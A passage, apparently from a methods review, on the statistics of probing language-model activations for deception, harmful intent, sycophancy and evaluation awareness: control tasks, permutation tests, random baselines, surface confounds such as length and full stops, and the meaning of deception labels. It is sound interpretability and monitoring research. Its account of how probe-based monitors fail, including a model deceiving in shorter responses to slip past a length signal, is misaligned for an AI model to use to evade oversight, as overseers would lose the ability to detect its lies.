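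In many deception datasets, the scenario recurs. Take 20 scenarios with ten responses each, where the scenario determines the real label: ten scenarios produce deceptive responses and ten produce honest ones. A control task for this dataset has four steps:

1. Choose ten of the 20 scenarios at random, and label all their responses "A". Label the rest "B".
2. Split the data, train the probe and score it exactly as with the real labels.
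3. Repeat with new random choices, and average the control scores.
4. Subtract this average from the real score.

If the researcher splits the data by response, a probe that recognizes a scenario can reuse that scenario's random label on the test set, and a linear probe can easily memorize 20 scenarios. If the real AUROC is 0.98 and the control averages 0.96, selectivity is only 0.02, so the probe could have achieved almost all of its score by memorizing scenarios. This doesn't prove that it did, since a probe that detects deception would get the same score.

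Random labels on single responses would have missed the problem entirely. That control would average 0.5 and give an apparent selectivity of 0.48.

To find out which explanation is right, the researcher has to hold out whole scenarios. The control AUROC then falls to 0.5 on average, because the random labels of new scenarios are unpredictable, and the AUROC on the real labels shows how well the probe generalizes to new scenarios. A single control run is too noisy to be useful here. If the test set has four scenarios, two with each label, and the probe gives all responses to a scenario nearly the same score, the control AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.32.

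Another control, for scenarios in which the model lies only some of the time, is to shuffle the real labels within each scenario and retrain the probe. This preserves each scenario's rate of lying, so the control measures how well a probe can score by identifying the scenario alone. Suppose the model lies in eight of ten responses to half of the scenarios, and in two of ten responses to the other half. A probe that ranks the scenarios by how often the model lies will get an AUROC of 0.80, even if it can't distinguish a lie from an honest answer to the same prompt. If the real probe scores 0.85 and the control 0.80, only the 0.05 difference reflects anything beyond the scenario.

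### Controls for position in a chain of thought

Holding out whole units is not always possible. Token positions, for example, appear in both the training and the test set because every response has a first token, a second token and so on. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) built controls for this case in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*.

In one study, researchers had a model solve problems step by step and saved its activation at each token. They then asked the same question without allowing any reasoning, and replaced one activation in that run with a saved one. If the model now answered correctly, they labelled the saved activation "recovering", and otherwise "failed". Linear probes predicted these labels on 25 tasks. Since activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, a probe could do well just by estimating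 the token's position in the reasoning.

The "origin" control gives each position one random label for all questions, like the random labels for whole scenarios. The "within-position" control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate. The table shows averages over the 25 tasks.

| Model | Real AUROC | Origin control | Within-position control |
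|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The within-position control shows that knowing how often each position succeeds would raise the AUROC only slightly above chance. Subtracting the control's AUROC from the probe's leaves a selectivity of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so position explains little of the probes' success. But a control task only rules out the shortcut that its random labels were designed to reproduce. Activations from an easy question may recover the answer whichever position they come from, and a probe that detects easy questions would pass both controls.

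Mehrafarin and Konstas also applied each probe to the other tasks, but dropped the origin control for this test. One task's random position labels are unrelated to another's, so that control would score at chance, as random labels on single responses do. The within-position control is still meaningful, because tasks may share a tendency for early activations to succeed. It scored only 0.518 for Llama and 0.507 for Qwen, against 0.663 and 0.630 for the real probes.

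### Negative selectivity

Selectivity is negative when a probe scores higher on the control task than on the real one. Hewitt and Liang found an example with probes that predicted which word in a sentence each word depends on grammatically. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary followed one fixed rule in every sentence, attaching to itself, to the first word or to the last. A nonlinear probe reached 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7.

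The control was easier for this probe because it only required memorizing one of three behaviours per word, while the answer in the real task depends on the rest of the sentence. Reaching 92.3% accuracy still requires information about sentence structure, but the result doesn't show whether the activations already encoded that information or the probe computed it.

The same thing can happen with scenarios. If the model lies only some of the time, a probe might score 0.85 on the real labels and 0.96 on random scenario labels, because the scenario fully determines the random labels but not the real ones. The selectivity of −0.11 is no evidence against a deception signal. Shuffling labels within each scenario is the fairer control, because the shuffled labels are exactly as predictable from the scenario as the real ones.

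A small negative selectivity can also be noise. One of Mehrafarin and Konstas's 50 probes had a selectivity of −0.021 against the origin control. Its AUROC on the real task was 0.524, with a standard deviation of 0.053 across the five test folds, so it had hardly learned that task.

### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the premise that a probe can be too powerful. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, *I*(*T*; *R*), the number of bits by which knowing the activation *R* reduces uncertainty about the label *T*. Every probe makes some errors and so tends to underestimate this quantity. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe available, because a weaker probe chosen for its selectivity gives a worse estimate.

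The data-processing inequality strengthens the objection. For any function *c*, *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*)) ≤ *I*(*T*; *R*), because processing data can't create information. A model's activations are a function of its input text, so they contain at most as much information about deception as the text does, and exactly as much if the model's layers lose nothing. In that case, the activations would contain information about deception whenever deception could be inferred from the text, whether or not the model had done anything with that information. Hewitt and Liang accept part of this, writing that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves its input.

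Pimentel and colleagues propose changing the representation instead of the labels. Their control function replaces the activation *R* with a processed version *c*(*R*), such as a fixed vector for each word that ignores context. With that control, the gain, *I*(*T*; *R*) − *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*)), measures how much information context adds about the label *T*. Researchers estimate the gain by training one probe on each representation and subtracting the activation probe's cross-entropy loss from the control probe's. The loss is lower when a probe gives the correct labels higher probability.

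Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, show that the error in this estimate equals the amount by which the probe on *R* falls short of the best possible predictions, minus the same shortfall for the probe on *c*(*R*). The errors cancel if the two shortfalls are equal. If the loss is 0.5 bits per example on the control representation and 0.3 on the real one, the estimated gain is 0.2 bits. But if poor training accounts for 0.1 bits of the control probe's loss, the true gain is only 0.1. Liang and colleagues encountered this problem with routing signals, where an undertrained comparison probe produced false detections. Zhu and Rudzicz find an error of the same form for control tasks, so both methods require training both probes well.

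Voita and Titov (2020) offered a different reply, which Barez and colleagues recommend considering. They use description length to measure how easily a probe can extract a property, instead of asking whether it can. Suppose a sender must transmit 200 balanced labels to a receiver who already has the activations. Without a probe, this takes 200 bits. The sender can instead transmit the labels in batches. After each batch, both sides retrain a probe and use its predictions to compress the next one.

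If the probe learns from the first 20 labels to give each correct label a probability of 0.95, the remaining 180 take 0.074 bits each, for a total of about 33 bits. A probe that needs 150 labels to reach the same accuracy would take about 154 bits in total. Both probes would have the same final accuracy, but the property is much easier to extract in the first case.

Simple probes are still useful for testing claims about deception, although the objection is right about what "contains information" means. The interesting claim is usually that the model has already converted the text into a signal that a weighted sum of activations can extract. Later layers can use such a signal directly, and a monitor can extract it with little computation. A linear probe tests this claim better than a more accurate probe that does the conversion itself. The objection does apply to anyone who trains a large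 neural network on activations and then claims that the model "knows" it is lying.

### The dead salmon and the untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis, which did not correct for multiple comparisons, found places in the salmon's brain that significantly predicted the emotional content of the photographs (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, 2025).

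The researchers repeated the demonstration with a version of the language model BERT whose weights are random, so it has learned nothing. They gave it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several components of these activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at an uncorrected p-value below 0.05. A simple probe also classified held-out sentences with better than trivial accuracy.

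The two findings have different causes. The researchers expect a correction for multiple comparisons to remove the correlations, as it would for the salmon, but the probe's accuracy need not be a statistical error. A random network gives each word its own random vector, and averaging these vectors preserves a rough record of which words occurred. A linear probe can learn that "wonderful" and "awful" push the average in different directions. A permutation test would rightly find such a score significant, but that wouldn't show that the network had computed sentiment.

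An appendix to the paper therefore tests probes against untrained networks. The researchers train a probe on the real model, train others in the same way on 100 copies with new random weights, and compute the p-value with the same formula as in a permutation test. They tried it on three tasks:

| Task | Against random guessing | Against randomized networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT, 1,000 sentences | Every layer is better, with large effects | No layer is significantly better |
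| Part of speech, BERT, 500 sentences | Best accuracy in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are better, with much smaller effects |
| Coordinates of places, Pythia-160M | Word embeddings alone are about 100 standard deviations better | The final layers are about 25 standard deviations better |

For the place names, the researchers randomized the model's layers but kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. A probe could predict latitude and longitude from the embeddings alone, explaining about 45% of the variance. After the randomized layers, it could still explain about 38%. Much of the apparent "world model" was therefore available before the model's layers had done anything. (The fall from 100 to 25 doesn't mean that exactly a quarter of the effect survives, because the two comparisons divide by different standard deviations.)

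BERT may still represent sentiment despite the sentiment result. The effect relative to random networks grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have made it significant. The researchers point out that the layers that failed the part-of-speech test still contain part-of-speech information, much of which was already in the token embeddings. The test measures what training added. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would require at least 239 random networks, more than twice as many as the researchers used.

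Deception probes need a random-network baseline even when the response tokens are identical, as in the Apollo instruction pairs. An untrained network still mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, so a probe on the response may detect which system prompt came before it. If the probe did this nearly as well on a random network as on the trained model, its score would be little evidence of how the trained model represents dishonesty. A higher score on the trained model would show that training made the two conditions easier to distinguish, but not that the model distinguishes them as honest and dishonest.

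### What a random direction can test

Researchers also compare a probe with a random direction in the trained model's activations. They can choose this direction in several ways, each of which gives a different comparison.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Texts, labels and method of fitting the probe | Training made the property easier to decode |
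| Isotropic random direction, with all directions equally likely | The trained model's activations | The probe's direction does better than an arbitrary one |
| Covariance-matched random direction | The activations and the directions in which they vary most | The result is not just due to choosing a direction with typical variation |
| Probe fitted to shuffled labels | The activations and the fitting procedure | The real labels mattered |

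An isotropic random direction is the easiest baseline to beat. Its average AUROC is 0.5 for any dataset, because a random draw is as likely to produce a direction as its reverse. Only the spread around 0.5 can therefore provide information about the data.

The spread is usually small as well. Suppose activations have 4,096 components with equal, independent noise, and the two classes lie five standard deviations apart along one direction. A probe that finds this direction will have an AUROC above 0.999. A typical random direction has a cosine of about 1/64 with it, so the classes are only 0.08 standard deviations apart along the random direction, and the AUROC is about 0.52. These figures would be the same whether the classes differed in deception, length or language.

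Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used this baseline in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, which studies whether models distinguish tests from real use. They built a direction by averaging the differences in activations within 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then checked whether it separated 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 100 prompts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models. Random directions stayed close to 0.5 at every layer, and they concluded that the separation was specific to evaluation awareness.

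The comparison with random directions can't support that conclusion. MASK and WildChat come from different sources, so their prompts are likely to differ in topic, format and style as well as in purpose. A direction that tracked any of these differences could reach 0.7 while random directions still scored about 0.5. Ruling out such confounds requires evaluation and deployment prompts that differ only in purpose, or at least a comparison with a classifier that uses only the text.

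Another result in the study suggests that the direction may track something other than evaluation. When the researchers averaged activations over all tokens for one model, Nemotron, the AUROC in the middle and later layers was about 0.3. A threshold chosen on two other benchmarks put MASK's evaluation prompts on the wrong side. The direction separated the datasets, but the side the evaluation prompts fell on depended on the benchmark.

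Comparing a probe with random directions does not rule out overfitting either. A linear probe scored on its own training data can reach an AUROC of 1 even with random labels, while random directions still average 0.5. Heidari and colleagues avoided this error by testing on new prompts, not by comparing with random directions.

The random-direction baseline is more useful when a probe fails to beat it. Heidari and colleagues also checked whether their probe's scores predicted which responses would mention being tested. The highest correlation at any layer was below 0.19 in all six models, and in four of them it was lower than the highest correlation from a random direction. For those four models, this is good evidence against a meaningful link between this probe's scores and mentions of being tested.

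Wang and colleagues measured how much of the training loss's sensitivity to activations lies in the directions that a probe uses. They divided this share by *k*/*d*, the average share that a random subspace of *k* dimensions out of *d* would capture. A subspace useful for memorizing words could also beat a random one, so they took the logarithm of the ratio and subtracted the corresponding logarithm for a control-task probe. In the first 32 steps of training Pythia-1B, when the model had learned little, 59% of the resulting values were positive, not far from the 50% expected by chance, compared with 90% later in training.

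### When a shuffled-label direction does most of the work

A covariance-matched direction is a harder baseline, because activations vary far more along some directions than others. Researchers sample one from a normal distribution with the same variances and correlations as the activations. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes an experiment that changed the activations instead of just reading them, and compared such directions with directions fitted to shuffled labels.

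Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The hint strongly influenced the models' answers, and Eftekharizadeh tested whether the models also used their representation of it when they later explained those answers. In Llama 3.2 3B, a linear method could recover which option the hint named, explaining about 95% of the variance on held-out questions. Removing the fitted direction from the activations shifted the model's predictions at the start of its explanation only about 0.3% as much as changing the hint did.

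This effect was small but larger than that of removing a covariance-matched random direction in all three runs, which on its own might have suggested that the explanation depends on the hint. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels for which options the hints named, refitted the direction by the same procedure and removed that direction instead. This reproduced 61–76% of the effect, exceeding the 50% limit the study had set in advance.

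The scrambled direction may do so well because the procedure still builds it from real differences between activations under different hints, so it points to a part of the activations that hints affect, even though it no longer matches any particular hint. A random direction lacks this advantage, even when it matches the overall variation. The scrambling also changed which pairs of options the fit compared, so Eftekharizadeh treats the comparison as a stress test, not a perfect isolation of the hint's identity.

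Experiments like this one also have to compare how much each intervention changes the activations. Removing two directions of equal length can change an activation by very different amounts, depending on how far the activation extends along each. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the scrambled direction changed the activations about as much as removing the real one, so the comparison was fair. Llama 3.2 1B passed the study's test when Eftekharizadeh replaced the hint's component instead of removing it. But the intervention on the real direction changed the activations about three times as much as the one on the scrambled direction and about 12 times as much as the one on the covariance-matched direction. This difference in size could explain the result even if the hint played no special role.

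## Length, punctuation and other surface differences between the classes

Deceptive and honest texts may differ in length, punctuation or vocabulary, and a probe can separate the classes by any of these confounds instead of by deception. Control tasks do not cover these confounds.

Suppose a test set contains 50 deceptive texts, 40 of them long, and 50 honest texts, 20 of them long. A probe that measures only length gives every long text a score of 1 and every short text a score of 0. Of the 2,500 pairs of one deceptive and one honest text, 1,200 have a long deceptive text and a short honest one, so the probe ranks them correctly. Another 1,100 are ties, which count half. The AUROC is (1,200 + 550)/2,500, or 0.70.

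This probe easily passes an ordinary permutation test. If the researcher shuffles all 100 labels freely, the AUROC averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.049, and only about one shuffle in 24,000 reaches 0.70. Rejecting the null hypothesis is correct, because length links the labels to the activations. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2019) describes the same problem in brain imaging, where a classifier's success leaves it unclear which source of information drives its performance.

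To test whether a probe detects more than length, the researcher can shuffle labels only among texts of similar length (stratified permutation). In every shuffle, 40 of the 60 long texts and 10 of the 40 short ones carry the label "deceptive". The length-only probe scores 0.70 every time, so its p-value is 1. A probe that ranks every long text above every short one, but orders texts at random within each length group, also averages 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.029. It would need to score about 0.75 to be significant. A probe that also ranks long texts above short ones, but has an AUROC of 0.75 within each group, would have an overall AUROC of 0.81, and the test would very probably detect it.

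Researchers commonly use three other remedies: matching the classes on length, comparing the probe with a classifier given only the text, and subtracting the part of the activations that length predicts. In this simple example, all four remedies distinguish the length-only probe from one that detects deception perfectly.

| Method | Length-only probe | Perfect deception probe |
|---|---|---|
| Free shuffle, 1,000 times | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.001 |
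| Shuffle within length bands, 1,000 times | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.001 |
| Match on length, which leaves 60 texts | AUROC 0.50 | AUROC 1.00 |
| Compare with a length-only classifier | No advantage | Advantage of 0.30 |
| Regress out length | AUROC 0.50 | AUROC 1.00 |

Real classes differ in many ways at once, and researchers rarely know all of them.

### A full stop in a harmful-intent dataset

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, trained probes to separate harmful from benign requests. The 12 models were small ones from four families, each in a base version, a chat version and a version edited so that it no longer refuses. The study used separate prompts to fit the probe, choose the layer and evaluate the result:

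| Purpose | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | 100 from AdvBench | 100 from Alpaca |
| Choosing the layer | 50 from AdvBench | 50 from Alpaca |
| Evaluation | 370 from AdvBench, 200 from HarmBench, 100 from JailbreakBench | 500 from Alpaca, 250 from XSTest |

Every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop, while almost no Alpaca prompt ended in punctuation. A classifier using only the final punctuation mark had an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer therefore stripped the final punctuation from all prompts before extracting activations. The three withheld sources also offered some protection, because none of their prompts ended in punctuation. A probe that relied on the full stop would have classified HarmBench prompts as benign.

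Without the punctuation, the best method still had a mean AUROC of 0.982, but at a detector FPR of 1% it detected only 79.7% of harmful prompts on average. A simpler method, the difference between the two class means, had an AUROC of 0.975 and detected 70.6%, so the two methods differed by 0.007 in AUROC but by nine percentage points in detection rate. Detection rates at such a low FPR are also imprecise, because 1% of 750 benign prompts is only seven or eight prompts. For one model, the 95% interval for the detection rate ran from 45.5% to 84.0%.

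XSTest served as the hard control. Its safe prompts contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?", so a probe that detects alarming words should confuse them with harmful requests. Unexpectedly, the probe separated HarmBench prompts from XSTest (AUROC 0.979) better than from ordinary Alpaca instructions (0.961), and the other two harmful sources showed the same pattern. The probe may have detected intent, but it may also have used some other difference between the sources, such as XSTest's prompts being questions and AdvBench's being commands.

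XSTest also has unsafe prompts that share the alarming words of the safe ones, such as "How can I kill a person?". *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used both the safe and unsafe prompts, and tested each probe on prompt types it was not trained on. AUROCs ranged from 0.878 to 0.931 on four larger models. The models and training data differ from Llorente-Saguer's, but the lower scores suggest that separating prompts from one source is harder than separating prompts from two.

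Prompt length could have affected Llorente-Saguer's main results because the study summarized each prompt by taking the maximum of each activation component over the prompt's tokens. Longer prompts have more tokens, so these maximums tend to be higher regardless of content. This might help explain why random directions had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.74, after reversing any below 0.5. But this effect can't fully explain the main results, because the mean AUROC on four models was 0.993 when Llorente-Saguer used only the last token of prompts in chat format.

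The directions found using last-token activations and using maxima were about 73 degrees apart in the same layer. They were closer than two random directions, which would be nearly 90 degrees apart, but removing the last-token direction barely affected probes fitted to the maxima. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction specific to the extraction method and doesn't isolate the feature the model uses.

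### Screening 19 conditions

In their study of content guards, discussed earlier, Zhang and colleagues measured how much an ordinary permutation test can overstate results. They trained probes on plain prompts and tested them under 19 conditions on each of two guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. The 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts were matched by topic but not by length. Harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and benign ones 74, so length alone separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.654. The length difference was present in every condition.

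For each condition, one study ran a max-statistic test over 32 layers and two token positions, with fixed probes and 200 shuffles. It then repeated the test, shuffling only within each of ten length bands.

They could also identify some false findings without using the probe. In 12 conditions for Llama Guard and 14 for WildGuard, the language model the guard was built on could not restate any of the prompts. If the guard has the same limitation, it has no harmful content to represent in those conditions, so any significant result is a false finding.

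| Screen | Llama Guard 3: conditions admitted | Known false findings | WildGuard: conditions admitted | Known false findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free shuffle | 17 | At least 10 | 12 | At least 7 |
| Shuffle within length bands | 6 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Control floor added | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Item-level holdout added | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The free shuffle gave a false finding in at least 10 of 12 cases for one guard and 7 of 14 for the other. Shuffling within length bands reduced these counts to 1 of 12 and 3 of 14. A rate of 3 in 14 is still high for a 5% test, which suggests that the probe also picked up surface features other than length. However, the conditions reuse the same prompts, so errors may come in clusters.

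The control floor is a minimum score, which Zhang and colleagues set at two standard deviations above the mean AUROC of the conditions in which the base model could restate nothing. If scores are roughly normal, a further condition with no content would clear a floor built from 12 or 14 such controls about 4% of the time. The table shows zero false findings largely because they could come only from the same conditions that set the floor. But one condition on Llama Guard fell below the floor even though it had the smallest p-value that 200 shuffles allow and stayed significant with 5, 10 or 20 length bands.

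A floor does not account for a confound that is absent from the controls. As noted earlier, the probes can recognize prompts from the training data. This raised their AUROC by 0.147 to 0.238 in seven combinations of guard and condition, but by at most 0.048 in the control conditions, so the floor hardly reflected it. Testing on held-out prompts put one more condition below the floor, with an AUROC of 0.706 against a recalculated floor of 0.707. Its score ranged from 0.63 to 0.79 across random splits, so it is unclear whether it belongs above or below the floor.

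### Choosing the bands and interpreting the null

Stratified permutation works only if the bands are narrow enough. Chaibub Neto (2018) warns in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* that coarse bands can understate confounding, and recommends trying several widths. If "long" covers everything from 100 to 1,000 words, a probe can still use length within that band. But narrower bands are more likely to contain only one class, and shuffling labels within such a band changes nothing. Stratifying on more features makes this more common. Five length bands, ten topics and the presence or absence of a final full stop make 100 combinations, so 100 texts would average one per combination.

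One solution is to train a classifier on all the surface features together, sort the texts into bands by its held-out scores, and shuffle the class labels within each band. The shuffles then account only for the surface differences that the classifier has learned.

The average of the stratified null is easy to misread. In one of Chaibub Neto's simulations, with a strong confounder, the null was centred near 0.9 and the real AUROC was 0.98, so the classifier had learned more than the confounder. In another, the real AUROC was about 0.75, which was typical of the null (p = 0.59). Chaibub Neto proposed using the null's average to measure how much the confounder contributes. A year later, Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019) showed in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* that this measure is biased whenever the label affects the features.

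The 100 texts from the start of the section illustrate the bias. A probe that detects deception perfectly does not use length, but its AUROC averages 0.58 when labels are shuffled within length bands. Two-thirds of the long texts are deceptive and only a quarter of the short ones, so the shuffled labels match the real ones more often than they would if shuffled freely. The p-value is correct, but the 0.08 above chance does not measure how much length contributed to the probe's score.

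### Classifiers that see only the text

A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same examples and labels as the probe, but with word counts or similar features instead of activations. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared such classifiers with probes that detect malicious prompts in *False Sense of Security*. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word or short phrase as independent evidence, was 84–100% accurate and usually above 95%.

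They then made the malicious prompts harmless while keeping the grammar and length, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread". The probes correctly classified only 8–37% of these prompts as benign. When the researchers rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to 83–100%, so the probes had relied heavily on phrasing. The probes also flagged 40–80% of XSTest's safe prompts. This is compatible with Llorente-Saguer's high AUROCs on the same prompts, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. Safe prompts with alarming words can score above a probe's default threshold but below nearly all the harmful ones.

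Tsatsos found a clearer advantage for probes on XSTest, where their AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text-only classifier's 0.728. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.508. On prompts from OR-Bench, another benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model, and the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts. Matching the alarming words in one dataset therefore made the comparison fairer on that dataset, but did not show how the probes would classify harmless prompts written differently.

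A weak baseline makes a probe look better than it is. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier using only word counts had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreak attempts. For toxicity, its AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.836 when it had 500 labelled texts instead of about 5,000. A probe needs fewer examples because the language model has already learned which words have similar meanings. A word-count classifier that has seen "kill" but not "murder" cannot apply what it learned about one to the other. A probe can therefore outperform it even if the probe detects only alarming vocabulary.

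Common software for counting words discards punctuation and rescales the counts for each text, which hides most of the text's length. A baseline built on these counts would have missed the full stop in AdvBench. A baseline that also includes length, punctuation and short sequences of characters is safer.

Even a strong text-only baseline doesn't prove that a probe relies on surface features. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) studied responses that flatter or agree with the user. Text-only classifiers had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97 and trailed the probes by 0.01 to 0.03 on Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama. Sycophancy is visible in what a response says, so any competent text classifier should find it. The small gap means that the probe adds little as a monitor, but doesn't reveal what the probe detects. A weak baseline is easier to interpret. *The Point of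 No Return* (2026) predicts when a model's reasoning commits to deception. Predictions based on how often each word appeared were close to chance, while activations carried a useful signal, so vocabulary is unlikely to explain the probe's score.

### Matching the classes, or regressing out the difference

Matching the classes on length changes the data instead of the test. In the example with 100 texts, a researcher can keep 20 long and 10 short texts from each class. Length then carries no information about the label, but only 60 texts remain, and the standard deviation of a useless probe's AUROC rises from 0.058 to 0.075. The remaining texts may also be unusual. If most lies are long cover stories, the ten short lies could be flat denials, and a probe's score on them is weaker evidence of how well it detects lying in general. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) add in *Confound-leakage*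 that discarding examples can inflate a test score if the discarded ones were the hardest to classify.

Matching the classes on one feature doesn't remove differences in others, as the topic-matched prompts in the content-guard study show. The best approach is to match the classes when writing the data, as in XSTest, and then check the result with a text-only classifier.

A researcher can regress out length without discarding any texts. For each component *x* of the activations, the researcher fits a line *x* ≈ *a* + *c*·length on the training texts and replaces *x* with *x* − *a* − *c*·length. On those texts, the new components are uncorrelated with length, and so is any weighted sum of them, including a linear probe's score. A straight line doesn't capture curved relationships, so if a component is high for both very short and very long texts, most of that pattern will remain.

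With nonlinear classifiers, the procedure can add the confound to the data. Hamdan and colleagues tested an extreme case in which they treated the label itself as the confound, so removing it should have made prediction harder. On data about bank customers, a decision tree's AUROC instead rose from 0.75 to 0.98. When they first shuffled the features, so that the features no longer carried information about the label, it rose from 0.52 to 0.98.

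Suppose, for example, that a yes-or-no feature averages 0.50 among honest texts and 0.48 among deceptive ones. Subtracting each group's average turns the values 0 and 1 into −0.50 and 0.50 for honest texts, and −0.48 and 0.52 for deceptive ones. The feature was almost useless before, but now its exact value identifies the class. A decision tree can easily use such tiny differences. Random forests, neural networks and other nonlinear methods also improved on at least half of the ten datasets. With weaker simulated confounds, performance rose on five of the ten. These results matter most for neural-network probes.

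Chaibub Neto and colleagues compared the remedies on phone data used to diagnose Parkinson's disease, with age as the confounder. Matching removed the link between age and diagnosis, but after regression a random forest classifier had still learned age. They detected this by checking whether its scores depended on age among people with the same diagnosis. After regressing out length, a probe researcher can likewise check whether the probe's scores still depend on length among the honest texts alone.

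### When length is part of the lie

All these remedies assume that the surface feature is a nuisance. The full stop in AdvBench clearly was, because it came from the way someone compiled the dataset. But length can be a consequence of deception, for example if a model writes more when it lies because a cover story takes more words than the truth. Removing differences in length then removes some of the effect that the researcher wants to detect, which is known as over-control.

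In that case, the length-only probe with an AUROC of 0.70 does predict deception, and a monitor could reasonably use it, at least until the model learns to deceive in shorter responses. The free shuffle tests whether the probe predicts deception at all, and the stratified shuffle tests whether it does so among texts of similar length. Reporting both shows how much of the probe's performance depends on length. The stratified result is more relevant to a claim that the model represents its own deception, because a response can be long for many other reasons.

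Those other reasons can also make a stratified test significant when it shouldn't be. Suppose half of the topics in each class are complicated, and a response is long if it is deceptive or its topic is complicated, and short otherwise. Among the long responses, all of the honest ones are about complicated topics, but only half of the deceptive ones are. A probe that detects simple topics would therefore separate the classes better than chance among the long responses and make the stratified test significant, even though topic and deception are unrelated in the full dataset.

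If every deceptive text is long and every honest one is short, each length band contains only one class. Shuffling labels within bands then changes nothing, so the stratified p-value is 1 even for a perfect probe. Matching by length would leave no texts to compare. No analysis can separate length from deception in such data, so the researcher has to collect deceptive and honest texts of similar length, for example by giving the model a fixed word count.

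## Whether the label means deception

A dataset can match its classes on length, punctuation and vocabulary and still have labels that record something other than deception. When researchers call a response "deceptive", they may mean any of four things:

1. Someone instructed the model to lie.
2. The statement is false.
3. The model believes that the statement is false.
4. The model intends to mislead someone.

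In an ordinary lie told on request, all four are true, so it hardly matters which one the researcher recorded. In other cases, only some of them are true.

| Case | Instruction to lie | False | Believed false | Intention to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play: a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat | No | Yes | Depends on whose belief counts | Probably not |
| Honest error: the model tries to answer correctly and gets it wrong | No | Yes | No | No |
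| Failed lie: the model thinks Sydney is Australia's capital, so when a user tells it to lie it says "Canberra" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ignored instruction: a user tells the model to lie, but it simply answers correctly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Misleading truth: the model picks a true statement that will give the wrong impression | Yes or no | No | No | Yes |

Philosophers usually define lying by the speaker's belief and deception by the speaker's intention, so an instruction to deceive or a false statement is not enough to establish either. Beliefs and intentions are hard to observe in a language model, so researchers use behavioural tests instead. The Apollo instruction pairs are labelled only by the instruction. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses responses from Liars' Bench, a collection for testing lie detectors, and applies a stricter rule, under which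 a response is a lie if the model was told to deceive and answered incorrectly on a statement that it otherwise gets right. This excludes honest errors and ignored instructions. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes a rule that doesn't require an instruction to deceive. Researchers ask the model a question neutrally, then ask it again under pressure, such as a threat, and another model examines any answer that contradicts the first.

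Even a perfect label for false statements would miss statements that are true but misleading. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, wrote an honest, a false and a misleading answer to each of 97 questions. For example, the misleading answer to the question of what a hippopotamus eats is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. On three small models, probes trained on plain true and false statements flagged 79–84% of the false answers but only 47–57% of the misleading ones. They also flagged 18–28% of the honest answers.

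When Berger trained and tested the probes on statements placed in a dialogue, the probes flagged 64–83% of the misleading answers and 5–19% of the honest ones. Some of this gain could come from detecting answers that don't address the question, since the dialogue gives the probes a question to compare them with. Berger also inserted the answers instead of having the models generate them, so the experiment tests how probes classify misleading text and provides little evidence about whether they detect an intention to mislead.

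### Label aliasing

Label aliasing occurs when two properties receive the same label on every training example, so no probe trained on those examples can distinguish them. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu studied it with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, for instance that an access flag is set to 1, and a user who is either an "ally" or a "rival" asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial so that the letter alone does not reveal the bit.

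On ally trials, the true bit and the answer that the game prescribes are always the same. A "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" trained on these trials therefore use the same activations and labels, and get the same weights. Every statistic calculated on ally trials is also the same for both probes, including the held-out AUROC, the score in each shuffle of a permutation test and the p-value. More ally trials would make the estimates more precise, but they would still be identical. Only examples on which the two labels differ can separate the two interpretations.

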